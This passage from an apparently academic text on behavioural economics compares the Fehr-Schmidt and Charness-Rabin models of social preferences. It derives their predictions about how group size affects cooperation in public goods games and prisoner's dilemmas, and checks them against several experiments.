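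Whether growth helps or harms cooperation in the long run depends only on whether the share of free riders in the population is below the limit. For Fehr and Schmidt's own population, growth clearly harms cooperation.

### When players do not know who is in the group

Strangers in a one-shot experiment cannot know each other's α and β. A player can at best have an expectation about how many of the others will defect, and in this model that expectation is all she needs. Her utility from cooperating falls in a straight line as f rises, and so does her discomfort from defecting. Averaged over all the groups she might be in, the condition for cooperating is the same as before, with the expected value of f in place of f:

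$$E[f] \leq \frac{\beta - h}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

The expected share of defectors among the others equals the share of defectors in the population, whatever N is. In the public goods game with γ fixed, h doesn't depend on N either, so group size drops out of the condition exactly. A group of forty is much more likely than a group of four to include a free rider, but each free rider counts for correspondingly less.

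With 5 percent free riders, everyone else can therefore contribute at every group size, even in groups that turn out to contain more free riders than contributors would tolerate. With 10 percent free riders, nobody contributes at any size. Nobody contributes in Fehr and Schmidt's population either, because at least 60 percent of people are expected to defect. Uncertainty about types thus restores the "no effect" prediction, but with zero cooperation instead of the 40 percent obtained by assuming that everyone else cooperates.

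The cancellation requires people to expect the same behaviour from members of large and small groups. Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*. In their first study, 820 Americans recruited online each played one public goods game with 20 tokens and said how much they expected the others to contribute on average. With γ at 0.4 throughout, the average expectation was 11.5 tokens in groups of four, 11.0 in groups of twenty and 11.1 in groups of forty. Actual contributions were 13.6, 14.1 and 13.2 tokens, and neither measure differed significantly with group size.

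The model predicts this response to N, but it gets the level of contributions badly wrong. At γ = 0.4, h is 0.6, so even the fairest people in the assumed population would contribute only if they expected no free riding at all. The participants expected a good deal of free riding, since the others were to keep almost half their tokens, yet they contributed about two thirds of their own. No α and β within the model's restrictions would make anyone contribute if they expected more than γ/2 of the others, here 20 percent, to free ride. The flat response to group size gives some support to the cancellation, but other theories could produce a flat response too.

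### The prisoner's dilemma

Group size affects the prediction in the N-person prisoner's dilemma because h rises as the benefit is divided among more people. With b = 3c, as in Barcelo and Capraro's experiment, h is (N−1)/(N+2). A person with β = 0.6 and α = 1 tolerates a free-rider share of 22 percent in a pair, 12.5 percent in a group of three, 6.25 percent in a group of four and 1.8 percent in a group of five. She would not cooperate in a larger group.

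If players know who is in the group, none of these limits allows even one free rider, because one defector makes up at least a quarter of a cooperator's fellow members in any group of five or fewer. Every member must therefore be willing to cooperate. In Fehr and Schmidt's population, the chance of that is 6.4 percent for three players, 2.6 percent for four, 1 percent for five and zero for larger groups.

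If players do not know, the expected share of defectors, f, lowers the largest workable group. Substituting f into the condition replaces β with β − (α + β)f. With 5 percent free riders, a β of 0.6 falls to an effective 0.52, and cooperation stops after four players instead of five. With 10 percent, it stops after three. Whatever players know, the Fehr-Schmidt model therefore predicts that cooperation in this game falls with group size, and sooner than the rule for a group of cooperators implies.

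### What punishment changes

In the game so far, players could respond to a free rider only by ceasing to cooperate. Fehr and Schmidt also analysed a public goods game with a second stage, in which players see everyone's contribution and can pay to reduce the earnings of others. Taking one cent from someone costs r cents, with r less than 1. Selfish players would never pay this, so if everyone were selfish the second stage would change nothing.

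An inequity-averse player might pay to punish a free rider because he is ahead of her and punishment closes the gap. In the four-player game, the lone free rider has 25 cents and each contributor has 15. Suppose r is 0.2 and one contributor, with α = 4, spends 2.5 cents to take 12.5 from the free rider, leaving them both with 12.5. She is now 2.5 cents behind the two contributors who did not punish, but her utility rises from 1.7 to 5.8. The free rider would have had 20 cents by contributing, so he contributes if he expects the punishment.

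Fehr and Schmidt call such a person a "conditionally cooperative enforcer". She must have β of at least 1 − γ, so that she cooperates when others do, and she must dislike being behind enough to make her threat credible. Their Proposition 5 states that a group with E enforcers can sustain full contributions, even if everyone else is selfish, provided that each enforcer satisfies

$$r < \frac{\alpha}{(N-1)(1+\alpha) - (E-1)(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

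When players can punish each other, a high α favours cooperation, whereas without punishment it makes people quicker to stop cooperating. Equilibria with low contributions still exist, but Fehr and Schmidt argued that players would settle on full contribution, since it is the only outcome that is both efficient and equal.

Fehr and Schmidt applied the condition to an experiment by Fehr and Simon Gächter with groups of four, γ = 0.4 and r of about 0.2. With these values, one enforcer with α = 4 is enough, or two with α = 1. Assuming that the people with the highest α also have the highest β, Fehr and Schmidt calculated that 61.1 percent of random groups would meet the condition. In the experiment, roughly 80 percent of participants contributed everything in the last round. However, Blanco and colleagues found that the two weights were uncorrelated, and if they were independent in Fehr and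 Schmidt's population, only about 24 percent of groups would meet the condition.

### Punishment in larger groups

Fehr and Schmidt thought the effect of group size N on cooperation with punishment was ambiguous. The condition becomes harder for any one person to meet as the group grows, but a larger group is more likely to include at least one person with a very high α. They conjectured that a moderate change in size would make no difference.

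Fehr and Schmidt's condition suggests that cooperation declines steeply as groups grow. With r = 0.2, α = 4 and β = 0.6, a group of four needs one enforcer, but a group of ten needs seven. If enforcers have α = 1, all ten members of a group of ten must be enforcers, and such a group could cooperate without punishment. Repeating the 61.1 percent calculation for larger groups under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions gives about 34 percent for five players, 5 percent for six and 0.01 percent for ten.

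The cause is the cost of punishing, which an enforcer bears relative to everyone who doesn't punish. When she spends r cents, she gets 1 − r closer to the free rider, but she falls r further behind each cooperator who keeps his money. If there are N − E people who are not enforcers, one of them the free rider, her position improves on balance only if

$$1 - r > r(N - E - 1), \quad \text{or} \quad r(N-E) < 1.$$

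Even someone who cared only about being behind would need this to hold. At r = 0.2, it means that at most four members can be non-enforcers, however large the group. A single person with a very large α is enough in a group of five but not in a group of six, so it helps little that a big group is likely to contain such a person. Proposition 5 gives sufficient conditions for one pattern of punishment, so a group that fails them might conceivably sustain cooperation in another way, but anyone who punishes when others do not faces the same obstacle.

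In their later survey of the field, *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, Fehr and Schmidt (2006) claim that even a minority of people who care about others can give selfish people strong incentives to cooperate. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, a minority can do this in a group of four, but in a group of ten, at the same price of punishment, it takes a large majority.

### Experiments that bear on these predictions

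One test that Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999 was to measure people's inequity aversion in one game, group them accordingly and see whether the more averse groups contribute more. Dannenberg, Riechmann and colleagues (2007) ran a similar test in *Inequity Aversion and Individual Behavior in Public Good Games*. They classified participants by their choices in modified ultimatum and dictator games, then paired people with particular preferences to play a public goods game with and without punishment. The make-up of the pair significantly affected behaviour. The main influences were aversion to being ahead and information about the partner's type.

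Both findings fit the model, in which β determines whether someone is willing to cooperate at all and what she knows about her partner determines whether she acts on that willingness. They may also help explain why β predicted so little in the public goods game of Blanco and colleagues, whose subjects knew nothing about their partners. A subject with a high β may reasonably contribute nothing if she expects to be exploited. But beliefs cannot explain why most of the subjects with a very low β contributed. Neither experiment tested the effect of N, because both used groups of two.

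Carpenter (2006), in *Punishing free-riders*, varied group size with punishment available. His 735 participants played ten rounds in groups of five or ten, with γ at 0.375 or 0.75, and he reshuffled the groups after every round. He also varied how many of the others each player could observe and punish. Contributions were no lower in groups of ten, and they were significantly higher once he controlled for the other conditions. Groups of ten ended close to full contribution when players could punish all or half of the others, but contributions were much lower when they could punish only one.

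Players in groups of ten spent about 2.5 francs less on punishment per round than players in groups of five, and the overall average was 2.8 francs. Carpenter likened this to bystanders being less likely to help a stranger when others could do it. The Fehr-Schmidt condition roughly implies that fewer people will be willing to punish, but this did not reduce contributions as the condition would suggest.

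Carpenter's design gave large groups an advantage, however. A punishment point took 10 percent of the target's earnings, and earnings are higher in a larger group with the same γ. At γ = 0.375, the first point cost a player one franc. If everyone else contributed fully, it took 5 francs from a free rider in a group of five and 8.75 francs in a group of ten. Punishment was therefore cheaper in larger groups, a feature of the design that Casari had criticised.

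Xu, Cadsby and colleagues (2013) removed this problem in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of Punishment* by letting one token always take away three, so that r was 1/3 at every group size. Their 560 students at Zhejiang University played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some played in groups of four with γ at 0.4. The others played in groups of forty, with γ either at 0.4, which kept the marginal return the same as in the small groups, or at 0.04, which kept the multiplier the same.

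With γ at 0.4, punishment worked about as well in groups of forty as in groups of four. Among participants who played the rounds without punishment first, it raised total contributions by 65 tokens per person in the large groups and 70 in the small ones, out of a possible 200. Among those who played them last, the gains were 44 and 38 tokens. Neither difference was significant. Members of the large groups spent more on punishment, 33 and 26 tokens each in the two orders, compared with 11 and 6 in the small groups. With γ at 0.04, spending on punishment did not rise, and in the last round punishment added only about 3 tokens per person, compared with 11 in groups of four.

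The Fehr-Schmidt model cannot account for the result at γ = 0.4. When r is 1/3, the condition r(N − E) < 1 allows at most two non-enforcers, so at least 38 of the forty players must be enforcers. With the α and β values that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, even forty enforcers would not satisfy Proposition 5. Their conjecture that moderate changes in group size do not matter held up for a tenfold change, but the condition they reasoned from predicts that such a change does matter.

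One possible defence of the model is that Xu and colleagues kept each group together for ten rounds, so players could punish now to earn more later, which Proposition 5 leaves out. In the second study by Wu and colleagues, 1,132 people played only once, in groups of 4, 20 or 40, with the multiplier held at 1.6. Some were told that members could afterwards pay one token to take three from another member. This option raised cooperation overall, and its effect did not differ significantly between group sizes, though the estimates shrink as groups grow. The threat of punishment multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 2.8 in groups of four, 1.4 in groups of twenty and 1.3 in groups of forty. That decline would fit the direction the model predicts, but not its prediction that nobody in the assumed population would cooperate when γ is as low as 0.08 or 0.04.

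Xu and colleagues suspected that members of the large groups punished more because more was at stake for the group. With γ fixed, a contributed token is worth ten times as much to a group of forty as to a group of four, which should matter to people who care about the group's total payoff. An inequity-averse player doesn't care about that total, and in the larger group a free rider is only one of the thirty-nine people she compares herself with.

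## The Charness-Rabin model and its predictions for group size

The Charness-Rabin model describes people who care about the group's total payoff, and in particular about whoever has the least. It predicts more cooperation in larger public goods groups when γ is fixed, because people care about the total, and less cooperation in larger prisoner's dilemmas, because they care about the worst-off. The size of each effect depends on how people divide their concern between the total and the worst-off.

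### Weights for being ahead and behind

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, began with two players, A and B. They wrote B's utility as a weighted average of the two payoffs:

$$U_B = (1-s)\,x_B + s\,x_A.$$

The weight s that B puts on A's payoff is ρ when B is ahead and σ when B is behind. If A has misbehaved, s falls by θ.

Leaving θ aside, the two weights distinguish several kinds of people. A competitive person has σ ≤ ρ ≤ 0, so she never wants A to have more. An inequity-averse person has σ < 0 < ρ < 1, so she wants to raise A's payoff when she is ahead and lower it when she is behind. The two-player Fehr-Schmidt model is this case, with ρ = β and σ = −α. A person with social-welfare preferences has 1 ≥ ρ ≥ σ > 0, so she always wants A to have more, and puts more weight on A's payoff when A is poorer.

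Charness and Rabin thought that the standard experiments could not tell the last two kinds apart. A player who refuses a low offer in an ultimatum game reduces inequality and also gets revenge. A player who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma helps someone who would otherwise be behind her and also raises the total payoff. In a draft from January 2000, they listed the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games among the bad designs for comparing models of social preferences. That criticism is fair at a single group size, but varying the group size makes these games more informative, because models that make the same predictions for a group of four can make different predictions for a group of forty.

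### Twenty-nine simple games

To separate the motives, Charness and Rabin ran 29 small games with 467 participants, 319 in Barcelona and 148 in Berkeley, who made 1,697 decisions. In some games, one player chose between two divisions of money. In others, player A could take a fixed outcome or leave the choice to B. Participants knew that only one or two of their decisions would count for money, and each played both roles with different partners.

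The games in which only B made a decision give the clearest evidence about ρ and σ, because A had done nothing to deserve reward or punishment. One hundred units were worth a dollar in Berkeley and about 70 cents in Barcelona.

| Option 1 (A's payoff, B's payoff) | Option 2 (A's payoff, B's payoff) | Number of B players | Share choosing option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 | 750, 400 | 26 | 69% |
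| 400, 400 | 750, 375 | 80 | 49% |
| 800, 200 | 0, 0 | 36 | 0% |
| 300, 600 | 700, 500 | 36 | 33% |
| 200, 700 | 600, 600 | 22 | 73% |
| 0, 800 | 400, 400 | 32 | 22% |

In the second game, about half the players gave up 25 units to put someone else far ahead of them, which neither a selfish nor an inequity-averse person would do. In the third game, nobody destroyed both payoffs to remove a gap of 600. The best evidence for inequity aversion comes from the first game, where 31 percent of players kept A at 400 even though letting A have 750 would have cost them nothing.

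In the fourth and fifth games, B can give up 100 units so that A gains 400. When the sacrifice left B level with A, 73 percent made it, compared with 33 percent when it left B behind, so ρ is larger than σ. Social-welfare preferences are consistent with 97 percent of the 232 choices in the table, and inequity aversion with 75 percent. A model that rules out very little can score well on this measure, so Charness and Rabin also tested each model on only the choices where it permits a single option. Social-welfare preferences correctly predicted 54 of 62 such choices, and inequity aversion 49 of 106.

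They also estimated the weights from all 903 choices by B, including those that followed a move by A. Their statistical model treats everyone as having the same weights and making mistakes, which are rarer when they cost more. Without θ, it put ρ at 0.423 and σ at −0.014, which is indistinguishable from zero. With θ included, ρ was 0.424 and σ was 0.023, still indistinguishable from zero, and misbehaviour lowered both weights by 0.11. (Their table gives θ the opposite sign from their formula.)

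People in these games therefore cared a good deal about those poorer than themselves and, on average, hardly at all about those richer. The estimate of ρ is fairly close to the average β of 0.331 in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, but the estimate of σ is very different from the −0.467 that their average α implies. Charness and Rabin cautioned that they saw fewer costly refusals than other experimenters had, that their results depended on which games they chose, and that a minority of inequity-averse people was arguably consistent with their data.

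### The model for larger groups

An appendix extends the model to N players. Player i's utility is

$$V_i = (1-\lambda)\,x_i + \lambda\big[\delta \min(x_1,\dots,x_N) + (1-\delta)(x_1+\dots+x_N)\big].$$

The parameter λ measures how much a player cares about social welfare relative to her own payoff. At 0 she is selfish, and at 1 she gives her own payoff no special weight. Social welfare is a weighted average of the lowest payoff in the group, with weight δ, and the total payoff, with weight 1 − δ. The January 2000 draft called these preferences "quasi-maximin", after the rule of maximising the minimum.

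For two players, the formula reduces to the earlier one, with

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda(1-\delta)}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\lambda(1-\delta)}{1+\lambda(1-\delta)}.$$

Dividing σ by ρ gives 1 − δ. The estimates with θ included therefore correspond to a λ of about 0.43 and a δ of about 0.95. Since σ might be zero, δ might be 1.

Three-person games measure δ more directly. In two of them, player C divided money between A and B without knowing her own payoff, which the experimenters had already set. In the first, 24 participants chose between giving A and B 400 each and giving A 750 and B 375. The unequal option adds 325 to the total and takes 25 from the poorer player. Someone who doesn't expect to be the poorest herself prefers the equal option only if δ is above 325/350, or 0.93, and 46 percent chose it. In the second, the alternative to 400 each was 1,200 for A and nothing for B,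 which adds 400 to the total and takes 400 from the poorer player. She then prefers the equal option if δ is above 0.5, and 82 percent of 22 participants chose it. Taken literally, these choices imply that nearly half of people have a δ above 0.93 and that most of the rest have one above 0.5, though both groups of participants were small.

In a third game, C chose between 575 for everyone and an outcome with 600 for herself, 900 for A and 300 for B. A rival theory by Bolton and Ockenfels assumes that people compare their own payoff only with the average of the others' payoffs. That average equals C's own payoff under either option, so the theory predicts that nobody would give up 25 units to choose the equal split, but 54 percent of 24 participants did. Both the Charness-Rabin and the Fehr-Schmidt models can explain this choice.

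### Caring only about the total

Barcelo and Capraro first analysed a one-parameter version of the model, which leaves out the worst-off player. With δ at zero, the formula becomes a player's own payoff plus w times the sum of everyone else's, where w is the same as λ. An act of cooperation costs her κ and gives the others (N−1)m between them. She cooperates if

$$w \geq \frac{\kappa}{(N-1)m}.$$

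In the public goods game, the required weight is (1 − γ)/((N−1)γ). With γ at 0.5, it falls from 1/3 in a group of four to 0.026 in a group of forty, so more people meet the condition as the group grows (Barcelo and Capraro, Proposition 4). In the prisoner's dilemma, the others receive b in total however many there are, so the required weight is c/b at every N, or 1/3 at Barcelo and Capraro's stakes (Proposition 3). The printed proof of Proposition 3 adds up N − 1 payoffs instead of N for the case where everyone cooperates, but the resulting condition is correct.

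This rule doesn't depend on what the others do. Someone who meets it contributes in a group of forty even if the other thirty-nine contribute nothing, so free riders cannot set off the chain of withdrawals they cause in the Fehr-Schmidt model.

Charness and Rabin also estimated a version with one weight for both positions, 0.212, which corresponds to a w of about 0.27. A person with this weight would contribute at γ = 0.5 only in groups of five or more, and would never cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with b = 3c.

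The one-parameter version is hard to believe for very large groups. With four hundred players, it requires a weight of only 0.0025, so almost anyone with any goodwill should contribute everything. At γ = 0.4, the required weight falls from 0.5 in a group of four to 0.04 in a group of forty, but Wu and colleagues found that participants contributed about the same in both.

### Adding the worst-off player

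According to Barcelo and Capraro, the version with both λ and δ correctly predicts the direction of the group-size effect in both games. They left the "tedious computation" to the reader, but it is short.

Suppose at least one other player cooperates. The worst-off members of the group are then the cooperators, since each has paid κ. If one more player cooperates, each existing cooperator gains m, and the newcomer ends up level with them. The lowest payoff in the group therefore rises by m. Her own payoff falls by κ, and the total rises by (N−1)m − κ. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

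$$-(1-\lambda)\kappa + \lambda\big[\delta m + (1-\delta)\big((N-1)m-\kappa\big)\big] \geq 0,$$

which simplifies to

$$\lambda \geq \frac{\kappa}{\delta(\kappa+m) + (1-\delta)(N-1)m}.$$

In the four-player public goods game with δ = 0.5, for example, a lone free rider earns 25 cents, the lowest payoff is 15 and the total is 70. If she contributes, she earns 20, the lowest payoff is 20 and the total is 80. She gives up 5 cents to raise the lowest payoff by 5 and the total by 10, which is worthwhile if λ is at least 0.4.

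The table gives the λ that a person needs for each of four values of δ. Charness and Rabin's estimates imply a δ of 0.95.

| Game | N | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, γ = 0.5 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Public goods, γ = 0.5 | 40 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, b = 3c | 2 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, b = 3c | 11 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
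| Prisoner's dilemma, b = 3c | very large | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

For any δ strictly between 0 and 1, the requirement falls with N in the public goods game and rises with N in the prisoner's dilemma. So Barcelo and Capraro are right about the direction of the effect in both games, provided that people care about both the total and the worst-off. The effect disappears in the prisoner's dilemma if people care only about the total, and in the public goods game if they care only about the worst-off.

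With δ = 1, the rule becomes λ ≥ κ/(κ + m), which is the Fehr-Schmidt rule β ≥ h with λ in place of β. The player's social concern is then only for the lowest payoff, so she counts the m that her cooperation adds to it but not the number of people who receive m. Concern for the worst-off therefore gives her more reason to cooperate than concern for the total does in a pair, where m is 30 cents, but much less in a group of eleven, where m is 3 cents.

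Barcelo and Capraro call this second motive inequity aversion, and they found it surprising that the model needs two causes to explain the two group-size effects. The name fits the rule but is misleading about the motive, because people in the Charness-Rabin model never want anyone else to have less, whether they are ahead or behind. They cooperate less in a large prisoner's dilemma because their gift does little for any one person, including the poorest.

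The two models also disagree about very large prisoner's dilemmas. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, everyone with β below 1 eventually defects. In the Charness-Rabin model with δ below 1, the requirement levels off at

$$\frac{c}{\delta c + (1-\delta) b},$$

so people with a λ above this level cooperate in groups of any size, as long as someone else does. At δ = 0.5 and b = 3c, the level is 0.5.

A person with the estimated average weights, λ = 0.43 and δ = 0.95, would contribute to the public good in a group of forty but not in a group of four, with the switch at about ten players. She would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with up to three players but not with four or more. The predicted increase in the public goods game depends on the estimate of σ, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If σ is exactly zero, δ is 1 and λ is 0.42, and she would not contribute at any group size. The prediction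 that contributions rise with group size is more secure for a population in which people's weights differ, because the three-person games suggest that about half have a δ below 0.93.

### When beliefs about others matter

In the Charness-Rabin model, it makes no difference whether one or thirty of the others cooperate. It does matter if none of them do. The lone cooperator then becomes the poorest member of the group, and the lowest payoff falls by κ instead of rising by m. The requirement becomes

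$$\lambda \geq \frac{\kappa}{(1-\delta)(N-1)m}.$$

At δ = 0.5, the λ required to contribute when nobody else does is 0.67 in a public goods group of four and 0.051 in a group of forty. If at least one other person contributes, the requirements are 0.40 and 0.049. Someone whose λ lies between the two requirements for their group size contributes only if somebody else does, so a group of four such people could settle on full contribution or on none. In a group of forty, almost nobody's λ lies between 0.049 and 0.051.

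A player who is unsure about the others needs to know only the probability p that all of them will defect. Her requirement is then

$$\lambda \geq \frac{\kappa}{(1-p)\,\delta(\kappa+m) + (1-\delta)(N-1)m}.$$

Beliefs matter a good deal in a pair, where p is the chance that the other player defects, but they hardly matter in large groups, where p is close to zero unless cooperation is very rare. With δ = 0.5 and b = 3c, the requirement in the prisoner's dilemma rises from 0.34 for two players to 0.47 for eleven if people expect each of the others to cooperate with probability 0.7. If they expect a probability of 0.3, it barely changes, from about 0.48 to 0.47. The model therefore predicts a decline in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only if people think a single partner is reasonably likely to cooperate. It predicts an increase in the public goods game even if they expect little cooperation,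 since at a probability of 0.3 the requirement still falls from 0.46 with four players to 0.05 with forty.

Without the worst-off term, beliefs drop out completely, but only because the payoffs are linear. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, shows what happens in other two-player prisoner's dilemmas. Let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection, T the payoff of a lone defector and S that of a lone cooperator. A player who expects the other to cooperate with probability q should cooperate if her weight on the other's payoff satisfies

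$$w \geq \frac{q(T-R) + (1-q)(P-S)}{q(R-S) + (1-q)(T-P)}.$$

The numerator is her average cost of cooperating, and the denominator is the average benefit to the other player. In Barcelo and Capraro's games, cooperating costs κ and gives the same benefit whatever the other player does, so q cancels and the result is the earlier rule.

Beliefs matter again when the cost of cooperating depends on what the other player does. In one of Hashidate's examples, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, he gets −2 and the defector gets 2. Cooperating therefore costs a player 1 if the other cooperates and 2 if the other defects. The weight required for cooperation is 1/3 for a player sure that the other will cooperate and 1 for a player sure that the other will defect. If the players' weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, there are two equilibria, one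 in which everybody cooperates and one in which nobody does.

The second equilibrium is unstable, though. If players expect even 10 percent to cooperate, the rule implies that 14 percent will. If they then expect 14 percent, still more will cooperate, and so on until everyone does. Hashidate's example therefore shows that beliefs can matter for altruists, but it is weaker evidence that a population could get stuck in mutual defection.

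When cooperating costs more with a cooperator than with a defector, optimism instead raises the required weight, and there is only one equilibrium in which everyone follows the same rule. Hashidate compares these cases with an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, who kept T at 7, P at 2 and S at 1 and raised R from 3 to 6. Cooperation rose from 23 to 60 percent, as the model predicts. An altruist can ignore what the other player will do only at R = 6, where cooperating costs the same whether the other player cooperates or defects.

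### Withdrawing concern from people who behave badly

So far, the model has treated a player's concern for others as unconditional, but in Charness and Rabin's experiments it depended on what the other player had done. About half of the B players would give up 25 units so that A could have 750 instead of 400, as the table of simple games shows. When A had first turned down an option that gave each player 550, the share fell from 48 to 7 percent in Barcelona and from 50 to 18 percent in Berkeley.

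Charness and Rabin use the term "concern withdrawal" for people becoming less willing to help those who have behaved selfishly. Across all games where B could help A at a cost, B did so 44 percent of the time when A had made no real choice and 11 percent of the time when A had behaved selfishly. The figure after a helpful move by A was 36 percent, so kindness did not increase helping. B's choices to lower A's payoff without gaining from it were less sensitive to A's conduct, rising from 13 percent when A had made no choice to 19 percent when A had hurt B.

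Two of the three-person games show how strong this reaction can be. In both, A could have given everyone 800 but left the decision to C, who would get 400 either way. In one game, C could give A 100 and B 1,200, or A 1,200 and B 200. The second option has both a higher total and a higher lowest payoff, but 80 percent chose the first. In the other game, C could give A 200 and B 1,200, or A 1,200 and B 100, and 86 percent chose the first. Over both games, 83 percent of 36 participants gave A the low payoff.

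The appendix turns this into a model by giving each player a demerit score, which measures how far the weight on social welfare that best explains her behaviour falls short of a standard that others expect. As her score rises, the others care less about her payoff and whether she is the worst-off, and they may even want her to have less. Every equilibrium of the simpler model survives if everyone's actual weight on social welfare, λ, meets the standard. If the standard is higher than players' λ, mutual defection can persist because each player who defects loses the others' concern.

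Charness and Rabin don't derive a group-size effect from this version, but a simple case is easy to work out. Suppose a player cares only about the total and gives free riders no weight at all. If a share f of the others free ride, her cooperation benefits only (1−f)(N−1) people who count, and the rule becomes

$$w \geq \frac{\kappa}{(1-f)(N-1)m}.$$

One free rider in a public goods group of four raises the requirement from 1/3 to 1/2. In a group of forty, even 60 percent free riders raise it only from 0.026 to 0.064. Free riders deter contributions far more in the Fehr-Schmidt model, where, at the same γ, a typical fair-minded player stops contributing if more than 6.25 percent of the others free ride. In the prisoner's dilemma with b = 3c, 60 percent free riders raise the requirement from 0.33 to 0.83 at every group size. Withdrawing concern from free riders therefore lowers cooperation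 in both games, but it doesn't change the direction of the group-size effect in either.

### Direct tests

Cox and Sadiraj, in *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences and a New Model*, tested concern for the total payoff and concern for the worst-off in separate experiments. In both, one member of a group of four chose how much the other three would receive. Her own payoff was 15 dollars whatever she chose, so even a small λ should have been enough to determine her decision.

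| Test | Payoffs of the other three | Group total | Lowest payoff | Number choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5, 11, 11 | 42 | 5 | 5 of 33 |
| Total | 5, 20, 20 | 60 | 5 | 23 of 33 |
| Total | 5, 7, 38 | 65 | 5 | 5 of 33 |
| Worst-off | 5, 20, 20 | 60 | 5 | 2 of 32 |
| Worst-off | 8, 17, 20 | 60 | 8 | 28 of 32 |
| Worst-off | 9, 10, 26 | 60 | 9 | 2 of 32 |

The Charness-Rabin model predicts that participants will choose the last option in each test, but only 15 percent did so in the first and 6 percent in the second, so the formula is wrong in detail. Most participants would not take 13 dollars from one person to give another 18, or lower a middling payoff by 7 dollars to raise the lowest by 1.

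The failure is weaker evidence against the motives behind the formula than against the formula itself, because most people still chose a higher total over a lower one in the first test and a higher minimum over a lower one in the second. Charness and Rabin had noted that a more realistic model would let concern decline gradually from the poorest person to the richest, and such preferences can explain the middle choices. The Fehr-Schmidt model does no better on the first test, since it predicts the first option, which only 5 of 33 people chose. On the second test it predicts the middle option, which 28 of 32 chose.

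Two other experiments by Cox and Sadiraj bear more directly on cooperation. In the first, two people had 10 dollars each, and one of them could send money to the other, who received three times the amount sent. The sender was in the same position as a player in a prisoner's dilemma with b = 3c whose partner is sure to defect. An inequity-averse person would send nothing, because the two start with equal amounts. In the Charness-Rabin model, the sender gives money if λ(1−δ) is at least 1/3, the same condition as for cooperating alone. Of 30 people, 19 sent something. This result suggests a much stronger concern for the total payoff than Charness and Rabin's estimates, which imply a λ(1−δ) of about 0.02.

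The other experiment was the same except that the decider could also take up to 5 dollars from the other person. Only 3 of 32 people gave anything, and 22 took money. So large a change is hard to explain with fixed weights. In the two-person form, anyone who gives in the first experiment has a σ above 0.25, and would switch to taking in the second only if 2ρ + 8σ < 3. Since ρ is at least as large as σ, this requires a σ below 0.3. To explain the results, more than half of all people would need a σ between 0.25 and 0.3. A weight measured in one set of options may therefore predict behaviour poorly in another, even when the money at stake is the same.

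Cox and Sadiraj proposed a replacement, the egocentric altruism model, in which a player values everyone's payoff but values each extra dollar less the more that person already has. Her weight on others, θ, is less than 1. (This θ is unrelated to the reciprocity term.) In one version, her utility is

$$\log x_i + \theta\sum_{j\neq i}\log x_j.$$

Cox and Sadiraj did not apply the model to group size, but their formula gives predictions for the games of Barcelo and Capraro. If everyone else contributes to the public good, the θ needed to contribute falls from 0.26 in a group of four to 0.025 in a group of forty. In the prisoner's dilemma, any positive θ is enough in a pair, because a cooperator facing a defector would be left with nothing, but a group of eleven requires 0.27. The Charness-Rabin model with δ between 0 and 1 predicts effects in the same directions. The predictions for group size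 therefore require only that people add up the gains of others and care more about a gain to someone who has little, not that the formula treat the lowest payoff separately.

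## Averaging or adding up other people's payoffs

Fehr and Schmidt divide their inequality terms by N − 1, so a player in their model responds to her average lead over the others. Charness and Rabin add up everyone's payoffs without averaging them. The two models' predictions about group size differ more because of this choice than because of the motives in the models.

### Swapping the conventions

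Take a person whose groupmates all cooperate. By defecting alone she saves κ and finishes κ + m ahead of each of the N − 1 others. If she averages those leads, inequity aversion keeps her cooperating when β(κ + m) ≥ κ, as before. If she adds them up, the condition becomes

$$\beta(N-1)(\kappa+m) \geq \kappa.$$

The one-parameter version of the Charness-Rabin model adds up the other people's payoffs, so the person cooperates when w(N−1)m ≥ κ. If she cared about the others' average gain, she would cooperate when wm ≥ κ. Substituting each game's κ and m into these conditions gives the weight w she needs in all four cases.

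| Model | Weight needed, public goods game | Cooperation as N rises | Weight needed, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation as N rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion, averaged | 1 − γ | no change | c / (c + b/(N−1)) | falls |
| Inequity aversion, added up | (1 − γ) / (N−1) | rises | c / ((N−1)c + b) | rises |
| Welfare, added up | (1 − γ) / ((N−1)γ) | rises | c / b | no change |
| Welfare, averaged | (1 − γ) / γ | no change | (N−1)c / b | falls |

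When both models average, they predict the same direction of change in each game as groups grow. When both add, they agree about the public goods game but not the prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma with eleven players, a lone defector earns 13 cents more than each of the ten others, 130 cents in total, compared with 40 cents in a pair. Someone who adds up these differences therefore needs a β of 0.25 to cooperate in the pair but only 0.08 in the larger group.

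Because the full Charness-Rabin model mixes the two conventions, it predicts that cooperation rises with group size in one game and falls in the other. Its total-payoff term grows with the number of people who gain, while its worst-off term does not depend on that number.

### Partway between the two

Concern for others could also grow with the size of the group, but less than in proportion. Suppose that a person puts a weight of $a(N-1)^{-s}$ on each other player's payoff, where a is the weight she would put on a single partner. At s = 0 she adds up payoffs, and at s = 1 she averages them. She cooperates if

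$$a \geq \frac{\kappa}{(N-1)^{1-s}\,m},$$

which is $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma(N-1)^{1-s})$ in the public goods game and $c(N-1)^s/b$ in the prisoner's dilemma. If s lies strictly between 0 and 1, the first requirement falls as N rises and the second one grows. Every such value therefore predicts more cooperation in larger public goods games and less in larger prisoner's dilemmas, which is the pattern Barcelo and Capraro found.

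That result follows from the definitions, without any evidence about people. Nearly any value of s matches the two directions, so matching them is a weak test of the idea.

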